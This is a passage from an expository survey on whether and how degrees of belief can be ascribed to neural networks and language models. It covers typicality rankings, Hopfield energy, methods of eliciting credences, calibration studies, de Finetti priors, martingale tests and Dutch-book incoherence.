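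Considering every possible input is harder than checking a list. *Complexity and scalability of defeasible reasoning in many-valued weighted knowledge bases* (2023) establishes exactly how hard the problem is and gives faster encodings. Alviano and colleagues report that these encodings can handle networks with hundreds of units and search spaces of up to 10⁸⁰ combinations. Alviano, Bartoli and colleagues (2024) apply both kinds of check to multilayer networks. *Temporal Many-valued Conditional Logics* (2024) adds operators for time, to check how a network's activity develops before it becomes stable. *A framework for Conditional Reasoning in Answer Set Programming* (Alviano, Giordano and Theseider Dupré, 2025) extends this line of research beyond networks by applying typicality statements to the solutions of logic programs.

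### Choosing the inputs and naming the units

The modeler's choices can reverse these conclusions even though the network stays the same. If she leaves input a out of the plant example, b becomes the typical closed case, and typical closed cases now have warm pipes. If she counts an input as low-flow only when the activation exceeds 0.85, typical closed cases are no longer low-flow cases. If she uses merged rankings, the result also depends on which units she ranks. If she ranks only "closed", a is the only typical closed case. If she ranks both "closed" and "warm pipe", none of the three inputs ranks above another, so all three are typical, including c, which is not a low-flow case.

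She can defend some choices of input set better than others. Alviano and colleagues suggest that exceptions outside the data may be acceptable if the data are a good sample of the real world and mistakes are not too costly. Someone who needs guarantees about unfamiliar inputs would want to include those inputs. These are reasons for choosing an input set for a particular purpose, not facts about the network's activations.

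The names of output units have a firmer basis than those of hidden units. Training adjusts an output unit named "happiness" to be active for images that people have labeled happy, so the name describes what the unit was trained to do. Giordano and Theseider Dupré note that the meaning of hidden units is usually unknown. Their one example of a named hidden unit comes from a network of Geoffrey Hinton's that learned family relationships. The unit stands for a person being old, which lets them ask whether the husband of an old person is normally old too.

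A typicality check can help a researcher guess what a hidden unit means, but it does not determine the meaning. If all the inputs typical of a unit have a red jacket, or neither a round head nor a round body, they also satisfy every weaker description, so the check does not establish which description to use as the unit's name.

### Mapping states to statements

*A Semantic Framework for Neuro-symbolic Computation* (Odense and d'Avila Garcez, 2022) defines in general terms what it means for a network to encode a knowledge base, which is a set of logical sentences. The definition requires an interpretation, which maps each state of the network to information such as an assignment of truth values, and an aggregation function, which combines the information from the states in which the network settles. The network encodes the knowledge base if the combined information is the set of truth assignments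 that make all the sentences in the knowledge base true. For some logics, the set includes only particular assignments of this kind.

Their simplest example encodes three sentences: "A", "C if A" and "C if B". Units A and B feed a hidden unit, which feeds unit C. Unit A always switches itself on, and unit B always switches itself off. Suppose that at first only B and C are on. After one update, only A and the hidden unit are on. After another, C is on as well, and the network stops changing. If the modeler ignores the hidden unit and reads "on" as "true", then A and C are true and B is false in this final state. This is the right result in logic programming, where a statement counts as false if nothing supports it.

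The modeler also decides which units to ignore and how many updates make up one step. Odense and d'Avila Garcez describe a ring of three units, each of which copies its neighbor. With one update per step, the ring is stable only when all three units are on or all three are off. If each unit stands for a statement and the aggregation function collects the stable states as possibilities, the ring encodes "all three statements are true or all three are false". With three updates per step, every state returns to itself, so all eight states are stable and the ring encodes no information about the statements.

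A modeler who could choose any mapping could find any consistent knowledge base in any network that settles, by mapping the network's stable states to the truth assignments she wants. In *Neurosymbolic Deep Learning Semantics*, d'Avila Garcez and Odense (2025) warn that unless some principle limits the choice of mapping, any network counts as representing any logical knowledge. They would require the mapping to fit the data that the network learns from, but they say that no general conditions yet exist for ensuring this.

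They also discuss a class of networks that supply an ordering more directly. In a Hopfield network, connections are equally strong in both directions, and each state has an energy computed from the connection weights. An update never raises the energy, so the network settles in a state where changing any single unit would not lower it. These networks are equivalent to penalty logic, which ranks situations by the total weight of the sentences they violate. Lorini and Rozplokhas rank situations similarly, but from stored formulas rather than a network's connections.

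For example, let the light be green, and let one unit stand for "the valve is closed" (c) and another for "the sensor is stuck" (s). Give "the valve is closed or the sensor is stuck" a weight of 5, "the sensor is not stuck" a weight of 3, and "the two are not both true" a weight of 4. The energy is

E = 5 − 5c − 2s + 9cs,

where c and s are 1 if the unit is on and 0 if it is off.

| Closed | Stuck | Energy |
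|---|---|---|
| On | Off | 0 |
| Off | On | 3 |
| Off | Off | 5 |
| On | On | 7 |

The state with the lowest energy has the valve closed. But if both units are initially off and the "stuck" unit updates first, it comes on and then keeps the "closed" unit off, because switching on the "closed" unit would raise the energy from 3 to 7. The network settles with the valve open. A modeler who reads beliefs from the energy ranking would say the network believes the valve is closed, while one who reads them from the settled state would say it believes the valve is open. Both readings also depend on what the units are taken to mean. If the "closed" unit instead meant "the valve is open", the state with the lowest energy would have the valve open.

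### Typical inputs and plausible situations

Belief depends on how an agent ranks the situations that it *cannot tell apart*. A ranking of typical inputs would not provide this ordering, even if everyone agreed on the input set, the names and the mapping. In a multilayer network without memory, the input determines every activation, so two situations that produce the same input tie in every ranking based on activations.

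Suppose the only input is the green light. The network receives the same input whether the valve is closed, the sensor is stuck or the lamp is miswired, so the "closed" unit has the same activation in all three situations. An agent that ranked situations' plausibility by this activation would treat all three as equally plausible and have no belief about whether the valve is closed. In general, it would believe only what it knows.

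A typical case in this ranking can be rare. This is a problem for a defender who might reply that the ranking describes the network before any input arrives, when every input in the set is still possible. On that reading, "Typical closed cases are low-flow cases" means that the network would expect low flow if it learned only that the valve is closed. But if 200 mild smiles each activate a happiness unit at 0.90 and one enormous grin activates it at 0.99, the grin is the only typical happy face, although a happy face picked at random from the set is 200 times as likely to be a mild smile. Training a classifier encourages high activations for inputs that are easy to tell from other categories, and these need not be common.

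Giordano and colleagues use the method to explain what a classifier has learned and to verify its behavior, and none of this counts against that use. The four unusual combinations in the happiness experiment are useful to know about even if nobody's face ever produces them.

Settling networks come closer to providing the kind of ordering that belief requires. In the Hopfield example, the network's energy ranks different combinations of valve and sensor while the green light stays fixed, so the ranking compares situations that produce the same input. A multilayer network might also contain such a ranking if the activations produced by a single input represented a probability for each situation that could have caused it. Researchers would have to decode the whole pattern of activations to find this ranking, because ranking inputs by one unit's activation would not reveal it.

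A classifier's output can also be evidence of how the network interprets its current input. When the plant network receives input a, its "closed" unit has an activation of 0.95. If developers trained that unit to give the probability that the valve is closed, 0.95 is a natural candidate for the network's credence, and we can get it without ranking other inputs.

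## From a language model's output probabilities to its degrees of belief

Someone who ascribes degrees of belief to a language model may still have to supply probabilities, even though the model's output is already a list of them. The model works with tokens, which are words, parts of words and punctuation marks. Given some text, it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary and converts the scores into probabilities that add up to 1. To write a reply, a program draws a token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again.

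A language model's output probabilities are probabilities of tokens, whereas a credence is a degree of belief in a statement. After the words "The valve is", a model might give "closed" a probability of 0.3, "located" 0.2 and "open" 0.1. The 0.3 is an estimate of how likely "closed" is to come next. It depends partly on how often writers mention a valve's location, which has nothing to do with whether this valve is closed.

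### Adding up the ways to say yes

Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024), in *Are Language Models Rational?*, get from tokens to statements by asking a question. To find the model's credence in a statement p, they consider the prompt "Is it the case that p?" and the probabilities of the possible replies:

1. Add up the probabilities of all replies that express assent, such as "yes", "sure" and "I couldn't agree more". Call the total as(p).
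2. Do the same for replies that express dissent. Call the total ds(p).
3. Divide the first total by the sum of both:

cr(p) = as(p) / (as(p) + ds(p)).

The third step renormalizes by ignoring all other replies and rescaling the remaining probabilities to add up to 1. Without this step, the credence would be as(p).

Suppose an engineer describes the plant to a model, mentions that the light is green and asks whether the valve is closed. Replies that assent have a total probability of 0.40, replies that dissent have 0.20, and other replies have 0.40. The model's credence that the valve is closed is 0.40, or 0.40/0.60 ≈ 0.67 if the engineer excludes the other replies and renormalizes. At a belief threshold of 0.5, the model counts as believing that the valve is closed only if the engineer renormalizes.

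Hofweber and colleagues renormalize because some replies, such as one saying that an AI model cannot address the issue, have nothing to do with what the model believes. This is reasonable, but the ratio doesn't show how much probability assent and dissent had in total. If assent had a probability of 0.004 and dissent 0.002, the credence would still be 0.67, although the model would give neither answer more than 99% of the time.

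Hedged replies such as "probably" are harder to classify. Hofweber and colleagues leave them out so they can ask whether a model's hedges match its credence. Keeling and Street (2024), in *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, object that "probably" and "unlikely" also express an attitude to the statement, which is the reason for keeping "yes" and "no". If "probably" has a probability of 0.30 as a reply about the valve, counting it as assent raises the credence to 0.70/0.90, or 0.78. But "probably" expresses less confidence than "yes", and Keeling and Street see no obvious way to combine the probability of a hedge with the degree of confidence it expresses.

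They also point out that a model can give different probabilities when someone rewords the question, for example from "Did Fincher direct Fight Club?" to "Is it true that Fincher directed Fight Club?" So the definition has to specify either one wording or a rule for combining the probabilities from several.

Hofweber and colleagues limit their definition to what they call revealed belief. The definition uses the model's answers, so it would give the wrong credence for a model that lies.

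### Three ways to get a number

Elicitation is any procedure for getting a credence out of a system. Researchers mostly use three kinds with language models:

- **Token probabilities.** They read the probability of an answer from the output distribution.
- **Sampling frequency.** They ask the same question many times and count how often each answer comes up.
- **Stated confidence.** They ask the model how confident it is and take the number it gives.

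With one-token answers, the first two methods agree in the long run if the program samples from the unaltered distribution. But users can alter it with a setting called temperature, T, which divides every score before the model converts the scores into probabilities. Suppose "yes" has a probability of 2/3 and "no" 1/3 at T = 1. At T = 0.5 the odds of "yes" rise from 2:1 to 4:1, so its probability is 0.80. At T = 2 it is about 0.59. Another setting, top-p sampling, keeps only the most probable tokens, and a cutoff of 0.5 would make the model answer "yes" every time. Keeling and Street suggest a temperature of 1 and no cutoff, since these settings reproduce the distribution the model learned in training.

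Longer answers also need to be grouped by meaning. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) sample many replies to a question and use another language model to group those that mean the same, so that "Paris" and "It's Paris" count as one answer. They use the share of samples in the largest group as the model's confidence in that answer.

When a model states its confidence as a number, that number is also sampled text. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) distinguishes two accounts of where the number comes from. The model might read it off the token probabilities that produced the answer, or it might separately evaluate how well the answer fits the question. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) cites evidence that internal representations formed while the model is answering account for some variation in the stated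 number that token probabilities do not, which suggests that the number is more than a readout of those probabilities.

### How far the methods disagree

Most studies judge these methods by calibration. If a model is well calibrated, then, for example, 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are correct. The usual measure is expected calibration error, the average gap between confidence and accuracy.

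Good calibration can't establish which method measures a model's beliefs, because calibration compares a method's numbers with the truth rather than with what the model believes. If an overconfident model has a credence of 0.95 in answers that are right only half the time, a method that gives 0.95 is badly calibrated but measures the credence correctly. Disagreement between methods is more informative, because if two methods give different numbers for the same answer, at most one of those numbers can be the model's credence in it.

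Stated confidence and token probability differ widely, at least in small models. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) reports stated confidence 25 to 60 percentage points above token probability on the same questions, and 60 to 78 points above accuracy. Rephrasing the request for confidence gave the same pattern. According to *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence*, instruction-trained models with 3 to 9 billion parameters state near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, whether or not they are right. Stated confidence that varies so little can't distinguish a model's strong beliefs from its weak ones.

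Terranova, Birch and Ross (2026), in *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs*, compared the methods on 23 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters, in seven languages. On multiple-choice questions, token probabilities were best calibrated, followed by sampling frequencies, verbal hedges (converted to numbers using people's interpretations), and stated numbers. Some hedges and stated numbers implied less than 25% confidence in an answer chosen from four options, which is lower than even a random guess would justify. When a smaller group of models answered in their own words, both hedges and token probabilities were poorly calibrated, though hedges had a lower calibration error (0.49) than token probabilities (0.54).

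Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, found that the token probability of the same answer can change with the prompt. They took answers that five models had given to questions from four datasets, and measured the token probability of each answer after different prompts. The average was 0.149 after the bare question and 0.732 after the prompt that had produced the answer, which asked for a best guess and the probability that it was correct. The order of the answers also changed, and the chance that a correct answer scored higher than a wrong one rose from 0.57 to 0.76. In 8 of the 20 combinations of model and dataset, changing the prompt reversed which was better calibrated, token probability or stated confidence.

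Most of this shift came from the instruction in the prompt. This is probably because a model given only a question can reply in a full sentence, so a one-word answer is improbable as *wording* even if the model would give the same answer in a longer reply. Adding up the probabilities of all the replies that express assent reduces this problem, but the total still depends on the prompt.

Stated confidence also changes with an answer's wording and apparent source. When Kim and Kang supplied a correct answer in its standard form instead of another accepted form, confidence rose by 0.114 on average. Replacing a plausible wrong answer with the correct one raised it by only 0.056. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) reports that a model is more confident in an answer that appears to be its own than in the same answer from the user. This could be reasonable if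 the model were more reliable than the user, but then its stated confidence would reflect more than the answer's content.

The strongest models do much better. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, gave models 500 cases from each of three areas (medicine, a game of hidden roles and social science) and asked for 16 kinds of response to each case, including probabilities, bets and decisions. In the best models, a single stated probability predicted the other responses more than 90% as well as a much larger set of responses did, but in weak models it predicted them considerably less well. The ceiling effects in small models therefore don't justify dismissing stated numbers in general.

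### Training after pretraining

In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next token in a huge collection of text. Developers then train it further to follow instructions and give better answers. Hofweber and colleagues argue that this later training can turn a model's internal states into beliefs. A false belief is defective, but a state of a pretrained model is defective only if it makes the model worse at predicting text. If developers reward truthful answers, truth can become part of the purpose of those states.

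Yet the same later training often damages calibration. Nakkiran and colleagues found that pretrained models are well calibrated when they answer in a word or a sentence, with confidence measured by how often each answer comes up in repeated samples. Models with later training were not reliably calibrated. Their explanation is that if a pretrained model were 70% confident in a group of answers but only 60% were correct, it could predict text better by moving some probability away from its favorite answers, so pretraining should remove the mismatch. This works only if the model can tell, before it starts to write, how likely it is to give each answer.

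Reinforcement learning doesn't apply the same pressure, since it rewards individual answers rather than the probabilities behind them. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) adds that most benchmarks give "I don't know" the same zero as a wrong answer, so models score better by guessing. *The Alignment Paradox* (2026) tracks confident errors in one family of models through its training. They made up 1.16% of answers after training on example replies, 2.79% after training on preferences between replies, and 3.83% after reinforcement learning with automatically checked answers. The last rate is 13.7 times the pretrained model's.

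The effect depends on the kind of training and the elicitation method. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) reports that training on example answers restored good calibration to a model already trained with reinforcement learning. In experiments by Terranova and colleagues, instruction training worsened the calibration of token probabilities and sampling frequencies but improved the calibration of stated confidence.

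Suppose further training lowers a model's probability for "yes" from 0.99 to 0.70 and leaves its accuracy about the same. The training may have lowered the model's degree of belief, or it may have changed only how that belief affects its replies, and the output distribution is the same in either case.

### Answers that follow a chain of reasoning

Many current models write a chain of reasoning before they answer, and the final answer's probability depends on that chain. In *Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs*, Yaldiz, Spiliopoulou and colleagues (2026) sampled 64 chains for each question from three models with up to 8 billion parameters. In about 95% to nearly 100% of the samples, the answer token had a probability above 0.99, whether or not the answer was correct.

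Yaldiz and colleagues then replaced the model's reasoning with reasoning from a different question that supported the opposite answer. The model switched to that answer in 92% to 100% of cases, again with a probability close to 1. They conclude that the model merely extracts the conclusion of the reasoning when it produces the answer token. The token's probability measures how clearly the text points to an answer, even if the text is about a different question.

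One could instead average over the chains the model might have written:

P(answer | question) = Σ P(chain | question) × P(answer | question, chain).

Suppose seven in ten of a model's reasoning chains conclude that the valve is closed, three conclude that it is open, and the answer always follows the chain. The probability of "closed" is 0.7 averaged over chains, but 1 or 0 after any one chain. These numbers needn't conflict, because the text written so far is part of the model's local state. The model is in a different local state after a chain that concludes "closed" than after one that concludes "open", and it can have different beliefs in those two states. If the 0.7 is a degree of belief at all, it is the model's degree of belief before it starts reasoning.

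Smolin and Wilder measured how much a model's stated probability depends on the chain of reasoning that precedes it. For each case, they sampled five chains and asked for a probability several times after each. In the two models they tested, the choice of chain typically accounted for about half of the variation in the probabilities a model stated for the same case. A researcher who asks what "the model" believes therefore has to specify whether she means the trained network or one conversation with it.

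Averaging can give poorly calibrated probabilities. Nakkiran and colleagues found that chains of reasoning spoil the calibration of sampling frequencies even in pretrained models, as their explanation predicts, because the model often cannot determine in advance what answer its reasoning will reach. *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs* (2026) asked models for estimates of population statistics with 95% intervals and found that more reasoning effort did not consistently improve calibration.

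### Is there a credence to measure?

Keeling and Street argue that when researchers say "the model is 80% confident", they generally mean it literally. The disagreements would matter less if the phrase were only shorthand for a fact about the model's outputs. It can't be shorthand for token probabilities, because researchers ascribe credences in statements about films and capitals, not just about which token comes next. It is also more than a label for a useful warning signal, because many of these researchers want models to be honest about their own confidence and worry that a model could appear calibrated by imitating a calibrated person. That worry makes sense only if the model has a real confidence that the imitation could misrepresent.

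Second, they claim that language models plausibly have credences, but that nobody has established this. They take a credence to be a mental state that helps to cause behavior, as it does in people. The best argument would be that credences explain what models can do, such as finding their way around an environment described in text. But a model might do this using statistical patterns in language. Researchers can also train a second network that uses a model's activations to predict, better than chance, whether a statement is true. That suggests the model carries information about truth, but Keeling and Street note that the same prediction would be possible if the model had desires that happened to correlate with the truth. And even if the model has a state like belief, that state need not come in degrees, as credences do.

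The third claim is that current techniques may fail to track credences even if models have them. When a model states a number, it could by chance have stated a different one. Sampling frequencies avoid that problem but depend on the sampling settings, and nobody has explained why they should reflect a model's credence. Inferring credences from token probabilities requires a principle that connects tokens to statements, and Keeling and Street reject three candidates: the probability of "yes" alone, the total probability of all affirmative replies, and the renormalized ratio that Hofweber and colleagues use.

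The objection about chance seems the weakest. A noisy thermometer still measures temperature, and one can average several readings. Smolin and Wilder's results suggest that in strong models even a single reading is fairly informative about how the model will respond to related questions. The missing explanation is a more serious problem, because averaging doesn't help if the thermometer responds to something other than temperature.

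### Likely text or the model's opinion

*Express Your Doubts* (Wagner and Abend, 2025) argues that output probabilities also depend on the task the model is given. Its example is a biased coin. Suppose it lands heads 60% of the time. A model that continues ordinary text should give "heads" a probability that matches how people write about coins. If someone asks the model to predict the next toss and rewards accuracy, it should answer "heads" every time, so the right output probability is 1. The model should answer 60% only if someone asks for the probability of heads. A perfect model could therefore give three different numbers for the same coin.

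On this view, output probabilities *should* exceed the chance of being right when a model is trying to give the best answer. Wagner and Abend call it a "category error" to treat the difference as a failure of calibration. The argument is also a problem for the definition based on assent. Suppose a model has learned to maximize accuracy and is 60% confident that a valve is closed. When asked whether the valve is closed, it should always reply "yes", so the definition would assign it a credence of 1, correctly identifying which way the model leans but not how strongly.

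Older evidence supports the same conclusion. In *Language Model Probabilities are Not Calibrated in Numeric Contexts*, Lovering, Krumdick and colleagues (2024) gave models prompts that contained everything needed to work out the odds, such as one about a fair coin toss. The output probabilities still varied with the choice of words, their order and how common they were.

A defender of output probabilities can reply that they often do carry the right information. In the experiments of Nakkiran and colleagues, when 70% of a pretrained model's samples agreed on an answer, that answer was right about 70% of the time. This would be a strange coincidence if the distribution reflected only habits of writing. The reply works for pretrained models that answer briefly, but it is much weaker for models after reinforcement learning, whose probabilities tend to be close to 1, as Wagner and Abend would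 expect. Even for pretrained models the reply may not help, because Hofweber and colleagues doubt that a merely pretrained model has beliefs at all.

Wagner and Abend recommend asking the model for the probability outright. They concede that current models often state poorly calibrated numbers, but think better training can fix this, since for this question the accurate answer and the honest report are the same. However, a stated number is also text. A model might write "90%" because people often write it, and the models that Terranova and colleagues tested tended to give multiples of five. Training a model to state calibrated numbers would make the numbers more useful, but it wouldn't show that they report the model's opinion. Hofweber and colleagues also stress the difference between being 60% confident of something and believing that its probability is 60%. A model could state that the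 probability is 60% without having any particular degree of confidence in the claim itself.

### What a person still has to choose

A language model's output distribution for a given text is a fact about the model, and any researcher with access to the model can compute it. The valve monitor had nothing comparable. But to get from the distribution to a belief, a researcher has to choose the question and the text around it, decide whether the model reasons before answering, sort the replies into assent and dissent, decide how to treat replies that are neither, and set a threshold for belief. She also has to assume that the replies express the model's opinion and are not just text that is likely or that training rewarded.

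Some of these choices hardly matter when one answer gets nearly all the probability. If assent has a probability of 0.97, dissent 0.01 and other replies 0.02, the credence is 0.97 without renormalizing and 0.99 with it, and it stays at or above 0.97 however the other replies are classified. Anyone with a threshold of 0.9 would ascribe the belief. But a different prompt could still change the distribution, and reasoning can produce probabilities this extreme for both right and wrong answers, perhaps only because the reasoning has already stated the answer.

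## Do a language model's probabilities come from one prior?

A system's predictions can determine a prior without a modeler having to choose one. Suppose a system watches someone toss a coin and gives a probability of heads before each toss. If its probabilities treat the tosses as interchangeable, it predicts exactly as if it had started with a prior over how often the coin lands heads and updated that prior by Bayes' rule. Only one prior fits the predictions. The Italian statistician Bruno de Finetti proved this theorem, which raises the question of whether a language model's probabilities also come from one prior.

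### From predictions to a prior

Fortini and Petrone (2024), in *Exchangeability, prediction and predictive modeling in Bayesian statistics*, review the theorem and its consequences. A system treats outcomes as exchangeable if it gives the same probability to any two sequences that differ only in their order, such as heads-heads-tails and tails-heads-heads. De Finetti's theorem applies to endless sequences of this kind. It establishes that there is exactly one probability measure π over the long-run frequency of heads, θ, for which every particular sequence of h heads and t tails has the probability

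∫ θ^h (1 − θ)^t dπ(θ).

This π is the prior. The system's prediction for the next toss is the average of θ after updating π on the tosses so far.

For example, suppose that after h heads in n tosses a system gives heads a probability of (h + 1)/(n + 2). This probability is 1/2 at the start, 2/3 after one head and 3/4 after two. The system's probability for n heads in a row is therefore 1/2 × 2/3 × 3/4 × … × n/(n + 1) = 1/(n + 1). By the theorem, this must equal the average of θⁿ under the prior, and the only prior with these averages for every n is the uniform one, which treats all frequencies as equally likely. A system that used (h + 10)/(n + 20) would have a prior with most of its weight near 1/2, and one head would raise its prediction only to 0.52.

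Nobody has to write such a prior into the system. If the valve monitor printed a probability of "closed" with each green light and adjusted it after each inspection, its predictions could determine a prior over how often the valve is closed when the light is green.

Fortini and Petrone give the exact requirement for a system's probabilities to come from one prior. The system must ignore the order of past outcomes and, whatever has happened so far, treat the next two outcomes as interchangeable. The sequence must also be endless. Suppose someone draws both balls from a bag that contains one white and one black ball. The two orders are equally likely, but no prior over frequencies fits, because a prior that gave white any chance on the first draw would also give some chance to drawing white twice.

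### Today's prediction and tomorrow's

Researchers usually test a simpler condition, the martingale property. The current prediction must equal the expected value of the next one. Suppose a system gives heads a probability of 0.6, and would move to 0.7 after heads and 0.45 after tails. Its expected next prediction is

0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.45 = 0.60,

so it passes. If it would move to 0.40 after tails instead, the expected value is 0.58 and it fails. With only two possible outcomes, this is the same as treating the next two as interchangeable. Heads-tails has a probability of 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.18 in both cases, while tails-heads has 0.18 in the first case and 0.16 in the second.

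Passing at every step is necessary for exchangeability but doesn't guarantee it. The system that passed could give heads a probability of 0.5 after heads then tails, and 0.6 after tails then heads. It would still pass at the next step if it gave heads about 0.786 after two heads and 0.327 after two tails. Its predictions would then depend on the order of past tosses, so no prior over θ would fit them. Fortini and Petrone explain that the martingale property yields exchangeability only in the limit, as the predictions converge.

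A system that fails the test can still have a prior. The system that failed gives heads a probability of 0.6 on the first toss and 0.58 on the second, which would make sense for someone who thought the coin was wearing down. Any rule for predicting the next outcome determines exactly one probability measure over whole sequences, because one can multiply the predictions together. A language model with fixed settings therefore always has a prior over texts. The open question is whether this amounts to a prior over hypotheses about the world, such as the bias of a coin.

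Whether a language model's probabilities come from one prior depends on which hypotheses the modeler allows. *Elicitation without Backpropagation* (2026) describes priors over rules that predict the next outcome from the entire history, and treats de Finetti's theorem as a special case. With rules that flexible, some prior always fits, because the modeler can put all the weight on the rule the model follows. But no evidence could change such a prior, so it can't explain how the model learns.

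### Coin flips and patients

Several researchers had proposed that language models learn from examples in a prompt by approximate Bayesian inference. Falck, Wang and Holmes tested this in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?* (2024) by checking for the martingale property. They describe a drug company that has results for 50 of the 100 patients in a trial and uses a model to fill in the rest, one at a time. The order of the patients is irrelevant, and the results the model invents are not evidence. If the model is Bayesian, the martingale property therefore requires that its prediction for the hundredth patient be the same, on average, whether or not it has already filled in the others.

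In the simplest experiment, models were given 50 random zeros and ones and continued the sequence. Over 25 further digits, most models stayed within the range expected of a Bayesian predictor that started from a uniform prior, with GPT-4 the main exception. Over 100 digits, they left that range more often. When the data were numbers from a bell curve, every model except GPT-3.5 clearly failed. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 also failed when the data were short descriptions of patients with or without a symptom and a disease.

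The failures over long sequences are the least informative. A model with a 1% chance of drifting off task at each step will have done so in 22% of continuations after 25 steps and in 63% after 100. Falck and colleagues make this point too, and so concentrate on short continuations.

Chlon, Khamis and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization*, accept that these models are not exact Bayesian predictors, since reordering the examples changes their predictions. They measure how much more prediction error the models have than a Bayesian predictor, in bits, on a scale where guessing a fair coin toss has an error of one bit. After 256 coin flips, the extra error was 0.020 bits per prediction for Qwen2.5-7B and 0.011 for the larger Qwen2.5-14B. (Both figures are for predictions blended with a 1% share of even odds, which prevents probabilities of zero.) Chlon and colleagues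 also prove that averaging a model's predictions over all orders of the examples never increases the expected error.

Such small errors are good evidence that the models learn well from examples, but they reveal little about a prior, because most priors give similar predictions after so much data. The table compares three priors for a coin, including the one Chlon and colleagues use as their reference, which favors frequencies near 0 and 1.

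| Prior | Prediction after 2 heads in 2 tosses | Prediction after 180 heads in 256 tosses |
|---|---|---|
| Favors frequencies near 0 and 1 | 0.83 | 0.702 |
| Uniform | 0.75 | 0.702 |
| Most weight near 1/2 | 0.55 | 0.688 |

A prior influences the earliest predictions most, and these predictions are unstable in at least one common use of language models.

### Answering one question many times

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *From Drift to Coherence*, applied the test to ordinary multiple-choice questions instead of artificial data. They told Llama-3.1-8B to answer the same question repeatedly, with its earlier answers kept in context, and computed the exact probability of each option before each answer. If the martingale property holds, each option's average probability over many such series should stay the same from one step to the next. On a question from a commonsense test, the average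 drifted for about five steps and then stabilized.

A stable average is only a minimum requirement, since the predictions within each series could still shift in ways that cancel out. Kim and colleagues write that stabilization is "not sufficient to prove" that the property holds. They found two ways to reduce the early drift in both Llama-3.1-8B and OLMo-3-7B on 50 questions from three benchmarks. One is to start the series with a few answers the model gave when asked normally. The other is to train the model so that its early predictions match its later ones.

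Kim and colleagues suggest that the model has a coherent belief that takes a few steps to emerge, but their accuracy figures are evidence against treating the later distribution as the model's real opinion. On the common-sense test, Llama-3.1-8B was right 78% of the time when asked directly, but only 50% when they took its answer from a series. Accuracy also fell on the other two benchmarks, from 61.2% to 46.0% and from 80.5% to 62.6%. Starting the common-sense series with five normal answers brought accuracy back to 78%, so the answer the model settles on depends on how the series begins.

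A series could also pass the test for a reason unrelated to the question. Suppose a model chose between options A and B by imitating its earlier answers, writing A with probability (a + 1)/(n + 2) if a of its n earlier answers were A. This is the coin rule from before, so the series would be exchangeable and would determine a uniform prior. But that prior would be over how often the model will write A, and the model might have no belief about whether A is correct.

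### Updating on a remark or an argument

Other experiments test Bayes' rule on statements that differ in content. Imran, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2025), in *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?*, compared how models respond to evidence with how their own probabilities imply they should respond. One of their examples concerns a speaker's favorite author:

1. Compute the model's probabilities for "Jane Austen" and "William Shakespeare" after the words "My favourite author is". Their ratio is the prior odds.
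2. Insert the remark "I prefer reading social observers" before those words and compute the ratio again. This is the posterior odds.
3. Name each author first and compute the probability of the remark afterward. The ratio of these two probabilities is the likelihood ratio.

By Bayes' rule,

log(posterior odds) − log(prior odds) = log(likelihood ratio).

The Bayesian Coherence Coefficient is the correlation between the two sides of this equation over 6,460 comparisons. For the models that Imran and colleagues tabulate, the coefficient ranged from 0.48 for a small GPT-2 model to 0.74 for a Qwen 2.5 model with about 15 billion parameters. It rose steadily with size, and its correlation with the logarithm of parameter count was 0.906. The models had only been pretrained.

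A high correlation means stronger evidence tends to produce larger updates, but the updates can still be the wrong size. Every model changed its odds too little, with the average update on the logarithmic scale between 0.30 and 0.48 of what Bayes' rule requires. At 0.48, a remark four times as likely from an Austen reader would roughly double the odds of Austen instead of quadrupling them.

Some of this shortfall may come from the way people write. The likelihood comes from a text with the author first and the posterior from a text with the remark first, so the test checks whether the order of the two sentences matters. Someone who has just named Austen may not bother to add that they like social observers, though they might naturally say so before naming her. A perfect predictor of human text could therefore fail the test. Imran and colleagues acknowledge that token probabilities may not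 accurately reflect the beliefs that would guide a model's actions.

*Martingale Score* (He, Shirado and colleagues, 2025) examines how models' beliefs change during reasoning. A second model judged how confident the first one sounded at the start and end of its reasoning on forecasting questions, disputed value questions and questions about whether a conference would accept a paper. If a credence has the martingale property, its current value should not predict the direction of its next change. The score is the slope of a line that predicts the change from the starting belief. He and colleagues found that, across model families and prompts, beliefs predictably moved further in the direction they already leaned, which they call belief entrenchment.

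An agent can get a positive score without being stubborn. A cautious agent might give 0.8 to a set of claims of which 95% are true, and 0.2 to a set of which 5% are true. If it then learns the truth about every claim, its average belief rises by 0.15 in the first set and falls by 0.15 in the second, so the slope is 0.3/0.6 = 0.5, although each update was correct. The martingale property concerns the agent's own expectations, and this agent did not expect its beliefs to move that way. But He and colleagues also found that higher scores went with less accurate answers where they could check, which is hard to explain by caution alone.

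### Bets that lose whatever happens

In *From Prompts to Posteriors*, Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026) began with a more basic requirement, that the probabilities a model states obey the laws of probability. They tested this with Dutch books, which are sets of bets, each at a price the agent considers fair, that together lose money whatever happens. Probabilities that allow a Dutch book are incoherent.

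For example, Gemini-2.5-Pro gave a 50% chance that a Democrat would win the 2028 US presidential election and, in a separate chat, a 55% chance that someone other than a Democrat would win. If tickets were priced to match, one paying $1 if a Democrat wins would cost 50 cents, and one paying $1 if anyone else wins would cost 55 cents. Someone who bought both would lose five cents whoever won, because exactly one ticket would pay out.

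Filbry and colleagues tested three requirements, with ten scenarios for each. Most of the questions were about politics, markets and technology. These are some of the violations by Gemini-2.5-Pro in separate chats:

| Requirement | One question | Another question |
|---|---|---|
| An event and its negation add up to 100% | China blockades or quarantines Taiwan by September 2026: 35% | It does not: 88% |
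| A stronger claim is not more probable | Russia controls at least 70% of the Donbass in October 2026: 60% | It controls at least 75%: 80% |
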